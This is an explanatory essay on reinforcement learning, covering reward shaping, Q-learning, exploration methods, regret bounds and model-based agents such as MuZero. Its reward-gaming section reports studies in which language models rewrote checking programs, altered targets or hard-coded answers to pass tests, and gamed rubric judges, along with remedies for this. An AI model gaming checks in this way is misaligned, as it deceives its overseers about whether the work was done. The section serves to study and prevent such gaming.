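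In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it a bonus for moving closer. They did not penalise it for moving away, so the agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus on the part of each loop that led towards the goal. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem with a robot footballer, whose bonuses for getting the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

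### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add bonuses without changing the best policy. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is a rough guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives its normal reward plus the bonus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

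The agent gains potential when it enters a promising state and gives it back when it leaves. Over a trip through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_T$, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \cdots$$

The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ that comes from the second. The same happens with $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ and every later term until the end of the trip. What remains is

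$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the robot does. If the final term vanishes, the bonuses lower every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives conditions under which the final term vanishes. For a task that never ends, the discount factor must be below 1 and the potentials must be bounded. For a task that ends, the usual rule is to set the potential of every final state to zero. The bonus must also use the same discount factor as the agent's return.

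The designer could set the potential to 1 at the checkpoint and 0 in every other state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent then receives a reward of 0.9 for arriving at the checkpoint and −1 for leaving it. Because the agent leaves one step later, the −1 is discounted to −0.9, and the rewards for each lap sum to zero. Going to the goal is still worth 4.78, so it is now the best policy.

That bonus does no harm, but it doesn't help much either. A better potential reflects the distance to the goal. Suppose a state $n$ steps from the goal has potential $10 \times 0.9^{n-1}$, and the goal has potential zero. A step in the right direction then earns a total of 0, while a step from seven steps away back to eight earns $0.9 \times 4.78 - 5.31$, or about −1. The robot can therefore recognise a wrong turn immediately. Designers rarely know the true values, but Ng and colleagues show how to build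 potentials from rough estimates of distance or from subgoals.

The guarantee can fail if final states have nonzero potentials. Suppose the trip also ends if the robot parks at the neighbour's gate, which it can reach on the seventh step. Parking there earns no reward, but the gate has a potential of 12 because it is near the customer. Since the trip ends there, the robot never has to give this potential back. Leaving out the starting potential, which is the same for both choices, parking is worth $12 \times 0.9^7$, or 5.7, compared with 4.78 for the delivery. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately keeps potentials at final states, giving up the guarantee of an identical policy for a stronger effect on learning speed.

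Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary for the guarantee. Without knowing more about the environment, a designer can't be sure that any other bonus for moving between states will leave the best policy unchanged. Bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states usually don't have this form, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives another explanation of why shaping is safe. An agent that starts with Q-values of zero and receives the bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives no bonuses but starts with the potentials as its Q-values. Shaping therefore works like an initial guess that experience can correct, so a designer can use advice from an unreliable source. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds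 even if the potential is wrong or the designer keeps revising it. At each step, the bonus must subtract the potential in use when the agent left the old state and add the one in use when it arrived in the new state. Bahrpeyma notes that applying this rule becomes more complicated when an agent stores experience and learns from it again.

The guarantee does not cover learning speed. If lorries start using the robot's crossing, a potential that favours the crossing will not make crossing there the best policy, but it may lead the robot to try the crossing more often before it learns to avoid it.

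### Reward gaming

Shaping protects a goal that the main reward already expresses correctly, but the main reward is often only a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually goes along with what the designer wants. An agent can then earn high reward without achieving the designer's aim, which is called reward gaming or reward hacking. The circling bicycle was an early example. Researchers can measure reward hacking much better in language models, by training them on a proxy and comparing the results with a more reliable standard.

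Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Countdown-Code*. In each problem, a language model is given some numbers and a target, and must write a calculation that uses every number once and reaches the target. The model receives one file for its answer and another with the program that checks it, and it can edit both. During training it earns a reward when the check passes, plus a basic reward for correct formatting. It can therefore pass the check by solving the problem, changing the target, or rewriting the check so that it always passes. The researchers separately tested whether each answer solved the original problem, and counted an attempt as cheating if it passed the check with a wrong answer.

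In the first experiment, only two of eight ready-made models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The other six got better at the task. So an imperfect reward doesn't always lead models to cheat, at least in a training run of this length.

The results changed when the models were first fine-tuned on example solutions. The team collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept only the roughly 15,600 that passed the check. About 1.2 per cent of these were cheats. o4-mini had not been told to cheat, but sometimes did so because it couldn't find a correct answer. After fine-tuning, the models that had previously behaved well still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, however, several found the loophole within 100 training steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96 per cent of problems, while Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated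 at all.

The behaviour also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that cheated, for example by hard-coding the expected answers, rose from 3 to 38 per cent among those that passed the tests visible to the model.

The team then tried several remedies on this model. All of them brought cheating below 20 per cent, but with very different side effects:

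- Instructions not to tamper with the tests worked quickly but damaged the model's ability to do the task. With the stricter wording, correct solutions fell to zero, and with the milder one they settled near 40 per cent.
- A smaller reward for detected cheating allowed correct solutions to recover and keep improving. A cheat still earned between 0.25 and 0.75, which was more than an honest failure, but an honest success earned 1. The penalty also reduced cheating on HumanEval from 38 to 15 per cent.
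- Removing the cheats from the examples before training worked best. Cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78 per cent of the problems.

The last remedy requires someone to check every example against the true goal, but only once. The penalty needs only a program that detects when the model has edited a file it should have left alone. Both were easier here than in most real tasks, because the cheating was obvious and correct answers were simple to verify. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

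Larger models can also game their rewards. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text games with built-in loopholes. Most of them exploited the loopholes more often as the task got harder. Telling them to obey the rules reduced this behaviour but did not stop it.

Many tasks have no correct answer to check. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, studied a common substitute, in which a second language model, the judge, scores each response against a list of criteria. They trained models on medical and scientific questions using a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, the cheap judge and a stronger, more expensive one graded the same answers to a separate set of questions.

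Both judges' scores rose at first. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell by almost 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge also makes mistakes, so the size of the gap means little by itself. But if it were only stricter by a constant amount, its scores would not have fallen while the weaker judge's rose. The model's responses had also become more uniform and template-like late in training.

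To make the criteria harder to exploit, Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30 to 50 per cent of them at each training step. They used the same criteria for all answers to the same question, so comparisons stayed fair. Between steps 400 and 600, the largest model's average score from the stronger judge was 57 per cent with this method and 50 per cent without it on the scientific questions, and 30 and 28 per cent on the medical ones. Scores still declined, but more slowly, and the best scores during training were about the same with and without the method (between 67 and 70 per cent on the scientific questions). Stopping at the right moment would therefore have gained more than the method did, but a developer would have needed the stronger judge to know when to stop.

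### What the designer doesn't know

Reinforcement learning appeals to designers who cannot describe the right behaviour in advance. The same lack of knowledge makes it hard to choose a safe reward. To rule out every shortcut, the designer would have to know the outcome of every action the agent could take, and an agent that searches by trial and error may try actions nobody thought of. For example, Khalifa and colleagues' models found two quite different ways to cheat on one simple puzzle.

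Abel, Dabney and colleagues also prove that a goal may have a suitable reward in each of several environments, yet have no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to choose a correct reward, however carefully they think about the goal.

The checkpoint shows how a change in the world can cause the same problem later. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the goal on the seventh step is worth 5.31 and circling is worth 5.26, so the robot goes to the goal and the bonus seems harmless. If roadworks then add one step to the route, the goal is worth 4.78 and the best policy is to circle, even though nobody has changed the reward. Language models were also more likely to cheat when doing the task honestly was harder.

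A change can also affect the measurement itself. Suppose the company rewards the robot when the customer's doorbell camera detects the parcel. This works well while cameras cover only the doorstep. When customers install cameras with a wider view, the robot can get the full reward by leaving the parcel on the pavement.

A robot with a fixed policy would keep climbing the steps because reward no longer changes its behaviour, but one that is still learning may discover that it can earn the reward without climbing them. Learning throughout deployment helps an agent keep up with a changing world, but also gives it more chances to exploit a proxy that no longer matches the goal. The company therefore has to keep checking the reward for as long as the robot keeps learning.

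### Checks before and during training

Several problems are cheap to catch before training begins:

- Ask what the reward implies about hard choices. The robot's designer could calculate the 7 per cent collision risk in a minute and ask the company whether it agrees. A strict limit or a goal that depends on the past may need a separate constraint or a larger state.
- List the laziest ways to earn reward, such as circling, doing nothing or ending the task early. Estimate the return of each at the discount factor the agent will use, and compare it with the return of the intended behaviour. Then repeat the comparison with a longer route or a harder task.
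- Write bonuses that are only meant to help as differences in potential. Check that a loop earns nothing and that every final state has a potential of zero, including those that represent failure.
- Keep the scoring program where the agent cannot change it, and check example solutions against the real goal as well as the proxy.

The most important check during training is a measure of success that the agent is not trained on. It can be resource-intensive, because measuring a small sample at regular intervals is enough. The measure's direction matters more than its level. If it falls while the reward rises, something is wrong. This can happen early. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's accuracy fell from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 of a planned 476, while its reward went up. Saving regular copies of the agent lets the designer return to the best one.

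Tracking each part of the reward separately helps developers find the cause of a failure. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer questions by searching for information. It could earn points for searching often, citing sources and using the right format, even when its answer was wrong. The reward held at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. The developers first suspected the limit on response length and doubled it, but the collapse returned because the fault was in how the reward combined its parts.

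A person should also look at the highest-scoring behaviour, since they may recognise a trick that no existing measure covers. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) partly automate this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. At intervals during training, a language model reads samples of the agent's responses and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage. In clinical counselling and creative writing, this let training run longer before quality declined and improved the final results. The new penalties are also proxies, so they need the same independent check as the original reward.

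## Learning to act without knowing how the world works

In an unfamiliar town, the robot knows neither the collision odds nor the timing of the light. It can still learn its six action values for the crossing by acting and recording what happens. Getting the right experience is often the hard part, because the robot's records contain no information about untried actions.

### Samples in place of probabilities

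Under the best policy, action values satisfy this form of Bellman's equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s', a')\Big]$$

The sum weights every possible next state and reward by its probability, so a robot that doesn't know the probabilities can't calculate it. But each time the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, it sees one next state and one reward. Over many tries, the frequency of each outcome approaches its probability, so the average over the observed outcomes approaches the sum.

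When the robot waits on red, for example, one wait in five is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and the others are worth $0.9 \times 6.4$, or about 5.8. The average is again 6.4, and the robot can learn this value without working out how often the light changes.

However, the 10 and the 6.4 in this calculation are themselves action values that the robot has yet to learn. Q-learning, the method that Watkins introduced in 1989, uses the robot's current estimates in their place. After each step it makes the update

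$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The bracket is the difference between what the step now appears to be worth and what the robot expected.

Suppose the robot drives from its depot to a junction, and from there to a customer, where it earns 10. All estimates start at 0, the discount factor is 0.9 and the step size is 0.5. On the first trip, the drive to the junction earns nothing and the junction's estimated value is still 0, so the estimate for the depot stays at 0. The drive to the customer then earns 10, and the estimate for the junction moves halfway there, to 5. On the second trip, leaving the depot appears to be worth $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, so the depot's estimate moves halfway from 0 to 4.5, which is 2.25.

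| After trip | Depot | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

With more trips, the estimates approach 9 and 10. Each trip extends the reward's effect back by only one step, so on a 20-step route the first step's estimate would stay at 0 until the twentieth trip. Murphy describes a faster variant that adds up the rewards of several steps before relying on an estimate.

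The "max" in the update matters when the robot experiments. If the robot turns into a dead end at the junction on its fourth trip, an action with an estimated value of 0, Q-learning still updates the depot using the junction's best action, so the depot's estimate rises to about 6.2. SARSA, a related method, uses the action the robot took next and would lower the estimate to 2.25. SARSA learns the value of the robot's behaviour, including its experiments. Q-learning estimates the value of the best behaviour regardless of what the robot does, so it can learn from trips with poor choices or from another system's records.

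### When Q-learning is sure to succeed

Besides bounded rewards, fixed rules and endless tries of every action in every state, the proof that Q-learning finds the true values needs two things. The robot must keep a separate entry for every pair of state and action, and the step sizes for each pair must shrink at the right speed:

$$\sum_n \alpha_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_n \alpha_n^2 < \infty$$

The first condition lets the estimate move as far as it needs to, however wrong it was at the start. The second makes the effect of chance shrink to zero. A step size of $1/n$ on the $n$-th visit meets both conditions, and it gives the plain average when the targets stay fixed.

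In practice, most of these conditions tend to fail. Designers often keep the step size constant so that the agent can keep adapting. Trying every action in every state infinitely often is impossible, and even a modest number of tries can take too long. A robot that distinguishes 1,000 places, 10 battery levels and 24 hours of the day, with three actions in each state, has 720,000 entries to fill. Trying each one 100 times at ten seconds per step would take almost 23 years.

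The usual solution is to replace the table with a neural network, which estimates the values of states the agent has never visited from those of similar states it has visited, but the guarantee is then lost. Murphy describes a "deadly triad" of three things that together can make learning unstable: approximate values, updates that rely on the agent's own estimates, and experience from a policy other than the one the agent is learning about.

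A tiny example shows how this happens. Imagine a network with a single weight $w$ that estimates the value of one street as $w$ and of the next street as $2w$. Neither street ever earns a reward, so the correct weight is 0. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, an update after driving from the first street to the second changes the weight to

$$w + 0.1\,(0.9 \times 2w - w) = 1.08\,w$$

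The update is meant to bring the first estimate closer to the second, but it raises the second even more. If the robot's records contain only this step, a weight that starts at 1 passes 2,000 after a hundred updates. If the robot also learns each time from driving out of the second street, where the trip ends with no reward, that update multiplies the weight by 0.6. Together, the two updates shrink the weight by about a third per trip. The error therefore shrinks towards zero when the robot learns from its own complete trips, but grows when it learns only from this selection of old records.

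One common remedy is the target network, a copy of the network that stays fixed for a while and supplies the estimates on the right-hand side of the update. DeepMind's deep Q-network used one when it learned to play Atari games from the screen image, in many cases better than people. Murphy also reports a 2024 proof that learning converges even under the triad if the network is wide enough and certain of its weights and internal signals stay within bounds.

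Q-learning also tends to overestimate the value of actions, even when it stores its estimates in a table. It uses the highest of several uncertain estimates, which is usually too high. If ten streets are all worth 0 and each estimate is wrong by +1 or −1 at random, the highest estimate will almost certainly be 1. Double Q-learning reduces this error by keeping two sets of estimates, one to choose the best action and the other to evaluate it.

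### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods need no table of action values. The policy itself has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and learning changes them in whatever direction raises the expected return. That direction is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. The simplest method, REINFORCE, replaces $Q(s,a)$ with the return that the agent actually received. Each action becomes more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. The formula again uses sampled trips instead of the probabilities of the world's responses.

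For example, a robot might turn left at the junction with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ starts at 0, so it initially turns left half the time. A left turn takes it to the customer and has a return of 10. With a step size of 0.1, the first left turn raises $\theta$ by $0.1 \times 10 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, which increases the probability of turning left from 50 to 62 per cent. A right turn leads nowhere and has a return of 0, so it leaves $\theta$ unchanged.

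This approach suits actions such as steering angles because a policy can output an angle directly. Q-learning has to find the best action at every update, which is awkward when there are infinitely many. However, the policy formula requires experience from the current policy, so the basic methods discard old trips, and individual returns can be very noisy. Many systems combine the two approaches, using learned values to steady the policy's updates. The 2025 paper *Evolutionary Policy Optimization* describes neuroevolution, an alternative that uses no gradients, as testing a population of policies and building on the better ones.

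Neither Q-learning nor REINFORCE can learn from rewards that the agent never finds. If every reward is 0, a Q-table that starts at 0 stays at 0, and every REINFORCE update is 0 because it is multiplied by the episode's total reward.

### Four ways to explore

Suppose a robot has driven the main road 100 times, with an average return of 6, and an alley four times, with an average return of 5. The main road looks better so far, but the alley's average is less certain because it comes from only four trips.

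The simplest approach is to take the action with the best estimate most of the time and choose at random otherwise, say on one trip in ten. The agent doesn't have to track how uncertain its estimates are, the approach works with almost any learning method, and every action continues to be tried, as the convergence proof requires. It is also wasteful, because the robot will go on trying the alley at the same rate after a thousand bad trips. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) points out that random trials never rule out an action that the agent already knows to be bad.

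Optimism under uncertainty means valuing each action as highly as the evidence plausibly allows. In a common version, the agent adds a bonus of $c/\sqrt{n}$ to each action's average reward, where $n is the number of times it has tried that action, and picks the action with the highest total. With $c = 4$, the main road scores $6 + 0.4 = 6.4$ and the alley scores $5 + 2 = 7$, so the robot takes the alley. If the alley keeps averaging 5, its score drops below 6.4 after nine tries in all, and the robot returns to the main road. The method is appealing because the robot either collects a high reward or learns that the action is worse than it hoped, and the bonus shrinks.

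In posterior sampling, the agent keeps a probability distribution over how good each option might be. Before each trip, it draws one plausible value for each road and acts as if these values were true. If the robot's uncertainty about the main road has a standard deviation of 0.2, and about the alley 1, the alley's drawn value will be higher on about one trip in six. After 25 trips down the alley with the same average, that falls to about one in 80. The agent automatically explores less as evidence builds up. For problems with many steps, the agent draws a model of the whole world, works out the best policy for it and follows that policy for the entire trip. Osband and colleagues prefer posterior sampling to optimism for large problems, because a random draw is often much easier to compute than the most favourable possibility. Posterior sampling requires a starting distribution, and a badly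 chosen one can mislead the agent.

The fourth approach pays the agent a bonus for reaching states it has seldom visited. Where there are too many states to count, as with camera images, a second model estimates how unfamiliar each one is. This works with neural networks and gives the agent something to learn from when the real reward is always 0. But the bonus is only as useful as the estimate of unfamiliarity. For example, a robot that looks for new images might stop in front of a video billboard because the picture keeps changing. Osband and colleagues similarly argue that these methods work well only if the way the model measures similarity between states suits the task, and that this measure is not learned from the task.

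### The price of ignorance

An agent might face a lock that opens only after 20 correct choices in a row, each between left and right. Any wrong choice visibly resets the lock to the start and ends the attempt. The agent gets a reward only when the lock opens.

An agent that chooses at random opens the lock on a given attempt with probability $1/2^{20}$, so it needs 1,048,576 attempts on average. A second agent remembers which choices caused a reset and otherwise pushes on towards positions it has not reached before. It learns the right choice at one position from each failure and never fails there again. It can fail at most 20 times, so it opens the lock by the twenty-first attempt. On average it needs 11 attempts, because half of its first guesses are right.

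Neither agent receives any reward until the lock opens, so the difference between them comes from the resets. If the resets were hidden, and an agent had to enter all 20 choices before seeing only whether the lock had opened, a perfect memory would hardly help. An agent that never repeated a combination would still need about 524,000 attempts on average. Observations can provide information that the reward doesn't, but only if the agent has access to them and a method that uses them.

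Ordinary Q-learning learns nothing from the resets if its estimates start at 0. A wrong choice earns 0, as expected, and so does a right choice that leads to another position with an estimate of 0. But if the estimates start at 10 and there is no discounting, the estimate for a wrong choice drops to 5 at the first reset, while the estimate for the right one stays at 10. With this simple form of optimism, the agent never repeats a mistake, so it too succeeds by the twenty-first attempt instead of needing a million.

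Random trials also worsen an agent's performance after it has learned. An agent that knows the combination but still chooses at random one time in ten will choose wrongly at 5 per cent of positions, so it gets through all 20 on only 36 per cent of its attempts.

Osband and colleagues use a similar problem to compare methods. A boat crosses a square grid in $N$ steps, moving left or right at each one. In the far corner is a chest that contains either treasure, worth 1, or a bomb, worth −1, with equal probability. The boat reaches the chest only if it moves right every time, and each move towards it has a small cost. The agent also has to discover, in each cell, which of its two controls means "right". With 20 steps, their results come to roughly the following:

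| Method | Attempts needed to learn the best policy |
|---|---|
| Always act on the current best guess | Probably never learns it |
| Explore only for immediate information | Probably never learns it |
| Random trials | About a million |
| Optimism | At most 20 |
| Posterior sampling | About 40 |

The first method fails because the chest is worth 0 on average and the agent incurs a penalty for getting there. The second fails because, once the agent knows the controls in the first cell, moving right there brings a penalty and no immediate information, so the agent stops doing it. The methods that succeed plan for information several steps ahead, which Osband and colleagues call "deep exploration". The agent must also stick to its plan. Osband and colleagues note that an earlier method did not explore deeply because it drew a new random estimate at every step instead of once per attempt.

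### What the regret bounds mean

The lock is easy for a careful agent because each choice always has the same result. When results vary by chance, an agent has to repeat actions to learn which are good and which were just lucky. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) worked out how much reward an agent can lose by doing this in any finite decision process with fixed rules.

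In this setting, an agent acts for $T$ steps without a restart, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. Its regret is measured against the best policy's long-run average reward. The process has $S$ states and $A$ actions. Its diameter $D$ is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest.

Their algorithm, UCRL2, is optimistic about the world as a whole. It estimates all the transition probabilities and rewards from experience and puts a margin of error around each. Among all the models within these margins, it picks the one that would allow the highest average reward, and follows the best policy for that model. When the number of times it has taken some action in some state has doubled, it recalculates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its regret is at most

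$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T \log(T/\delta)}$$

They also proved that no algorithm can do well everywhere. For any algorithm there is a process in which its expected regret is at least

$$0.015\sqrt{D\,S\,A\,T}$$

provided that there are at least 10 states and 10 actions, the diameter is not too small and $T$ is at least $DSA$.

In both formulas, the regret grows roughly with the square root of time, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. An agent that learns for four times as long roughly halves that loss. The regret also grows with the number of states, the number of actions and the time it takes to recover from a mistake.

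The guarantee is much less reassuring with actual numbers. In a small world with 20 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 30, the lower bound on regret over a million steps is about 1,160. The upper bound, with $\delta$ at 5 per cent, is about 260 million, but an agent can't lose more than 1 per step on average, so its regret can't exceed a million anyway. The upper bound only falls below this maximum possible loss after about 120 billion steps, which would take over 37,000 years at ten seconds per step. UCRL2 may do far better on a typical problem, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

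Later work has closed most of the gap between the formulas. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) gives an algorithm whose regret, over a long enough run, grows as $\sqrt{HSAT}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Here $H$ is the span, the largest difference that the starting state makes to the total reward under the best policy. The span is never larger than the diameter and can be much smaller. The algorithm is the first to match the best possible rate with a practical amount of computation and no advance knowledge of the span. But the bound has a second term, which grows almost as fast as the first and depends much more heavily on the number of states. In the same small world, with a span of 30, the second term would be larger than the first until about $10^{87}$ steps, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

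*Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the constant in the lower bound only slightly, from 0.015 to between 0.0152 and 0.0291, depending on the size of the problem.

Results are better for tasks that restart, like deliveries. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, study $K$ trips of $H$ steps each, where the rules may differ from one step of the trip to the next. Apart from logarithmic factors, their algorithm's regret is at most of the order of

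$$\min\Big\{\sqrt{S A H^3 K},\; HK\Big\}$$

and this matches the lower bound for any number of trips. The second term is the most that an agent could possibly lose. It is the smaller of the two until the number of trips reaches $SAH$, which is 4,000 for 20 states, 10 actions and 20 steps. Up to about that point, in the worst case, no algorithm can promise much more than a small part of the reward. An earlier algorithm, UCBVI, had the same long-run rate, but its guarantee became optimal only after about $S^3AH^3$ trips, or 640 million in this example.

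The formula also implies that finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes roughly $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ trips. Doubling the trip length $H$ multiplies this number by eight, and halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by four.

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm builds a model of the transition probabilities. Methods like Q-learning store only values, so they need much less memory, and they can reach the same long-run rate. *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proved that one elaborate variant does, but according to Zhang and colleagues' comparison, that variant's guarantee becomes optimal only after about $SAH^9$ trips. In theory at least, an agent that doesn't model the world does worse mainly at the beginning, when poor performance is hardest for a designer to tolerate.

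### Mistakes the agent cannot undo

All these guarantees assume that the agent can recover from a bad experiment. UCRL2's bound includes the diameter $D$ because the agent may need up to $D$ steps, on average, to get back. If it cannot get back, the diameter is infinite and the bound is useless.

A better algorithm wouldn't help. Suppose the robot comes to two unmarked tunnels. One leads to a district where it earns 1 per step forever, and the other leads to a pit where it earns nothing and can't escape. The pit is on the left in one possible town and on the right in another. Whatever rule the robot uses to choose, it enters the pit with probability at least one half in at least one of these towns, so its expected loss there is at least half of what it could have earned. At the lock, the agent could use what it learned from each error on the next attempt, but here there is no next attempt.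 Only outside information can help, such as a sign, a map or a person who knows the tunnels.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study the last option. In their model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of surviving every round. Small risks matter because they accumulate over many rounds, so a robot with a one-in-1,000 risk per trip has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 trips. The agent can ask a mentor what to do, but only a limited number of times.

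In general, any algorithm either constantly asks a mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent can also learn it when mistakes can be catastrophic. As the time horizon grows, both its regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help approach zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this model. Its agent acts alone in states close to those it has already asked about, and asks for help elsewhere. A novelty bonus would instead encourage the agent to explore unfamiliar states. The method depends on a good measure of closeness, since thick and thin ice, for example, may look almost the same to a camera.

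The agent also can't judge such risks from its own record, because it sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. If each crossing of a frozen canal carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, a robot still has a 37 per cent chance of making its first 100 crossings safely. If no mentor is available, a designer can let the agent make its fatal mistakes in a simulator, or forbid some actions. Both methods require someone to know in advance roughly what the dangers are.

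### Recognising failed exploration

A learning curve shows the agent's average return as training goes on. When exploration fails completely, the curve is flat from the start. *Curious Explorer*, a 2021 study, for example, used two tasks with rare rewards, one of them a chain of crossroads with traps, and varied their length. Exploration was easy at length 5, but at length 20 REINFORCE obtained no reward, even with the study's own exploration method. TRPO, a more sophisticated policy-gradient method, improved greatly with the same help.

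A flat learning curve could also come from a programming error or a network that is too small. Shortening the task is an easy way to check. If the agent learns the short version but makes no progress on the long one, insufficient exploration is the likely cause.

Partial failure is harder to spot, because a curve that levels off looks much the same whether the agent has found the best policy or has stopped exploring. The boat that never visits the chest has a steady return of 0. Measuring how much the policy changes between evaluations can help. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) applied this measure to an agent learning to adjust the settings of a search algorithm. When training goes well, the changes are large at first and then shrink, but this agent got stuck in one poor policy or moved among several. Even with random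 actions on 20 to 50 per cent of steps, its best success rate under the original reward stayed below 0.1. The researchers then shifted all the rewards by a constant, which can make an agent's starting estimates optimistic by comparison.

Before adding more exploration, a designer should check that the agent is learning from what it has already found. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) proposes comparing the best return in the agent's experience with the average return of its learned policy. If both are low and close together, the agent has never found anything better, and exploration is the bottleneck. If the best return is much higher than the average, the agent found good behaviour but failed to learn it.

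Across a range of tasks and algorithms, Berseth found that the agent's best experience was two to three times better than its learned policy. Exploration bonuses and larger networks both widened the gap. The comparison is clearest when actions always have the same results. When chance affects the results, the best attempt may just have been lucky, so a designer should replay its actions several times before concluding that the agent missed something.

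## Supplying knowledge through learned models and earlier data

An agent that picks at random needs about a million attempts to enter the 20 hidden choices of a lock correctly, but only one if someone shows it the combination. Designers rarely have the whole answer, but they can often supply part of it. The agent can learn a model of its environment and practise in it, copy people who already do the task, or start from a network already trained on other data.

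The price of a real trial largely decides whether this is worth the effort. A program that plays thousands of simulated games an hour can afford to waste most of them. A delivery robot that makes 30 trips a day can't. The sources also have different costs:

| Source | What it needs | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | Real experience to fit it, and much computing | The agent may rely on the model's errors |
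| Demonstrations | People who do the task well | Little guidance in situations they never met |
| Pretraining | A very large body of related data | The agent inherits that data's gaps and habits |

### Practising inside a model

Model-based learning repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts and records what happens.
2. It fits a model that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action.
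3. It uses the model to plan its next actions, or to practise on simulated experience.
4. It acts again, and the new records correct the model.

Basic Q-learning propagates a reward back by only one step per trip. After a single successful trip, a robot with a model of the streets can work backwards from the customer and update its value estimates all the way to the depot in one sweep. Replaying stored trips would achieve this too. A model is more useful when it can also predict steps the robot has never taken, such as braking on a wet hill, from experience of dry hills and wet flat roads.

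Prediction errors accumulate, however. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, a 16-step prediction is entirely right 85 per cent of the time, and a 100-step prediction only 37 per cent.

Researchers often call a learned model a "world model", but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term also covers video generators and other systems, and that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. The agents MuZero and DreamerV3 differ in how much their models are designed to capture.

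### From MuZero to DreamerV3

AlphaZero needed the rules of chess, shogi and Go to look ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learned a model instead. The model predicts the reward, the value of the position and a good next move. The search needs nothing else, so the model doesn't have to predict what the board or screen will look like. Before each move, MuZero ran 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari games.

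MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games, a version that reused old experience had a median score of 731 per cent after 200 million frames per game, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100. The best agent in the comparison that learned without a model scored 431 per cent.

Search helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go. It played Atari well even with one simulation per move, and more than about 100 brought no further gain. Search still helped during training. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training method with Q-learning on the game Ms. Pacman, the agent learned more slowly and reached a much lower score.

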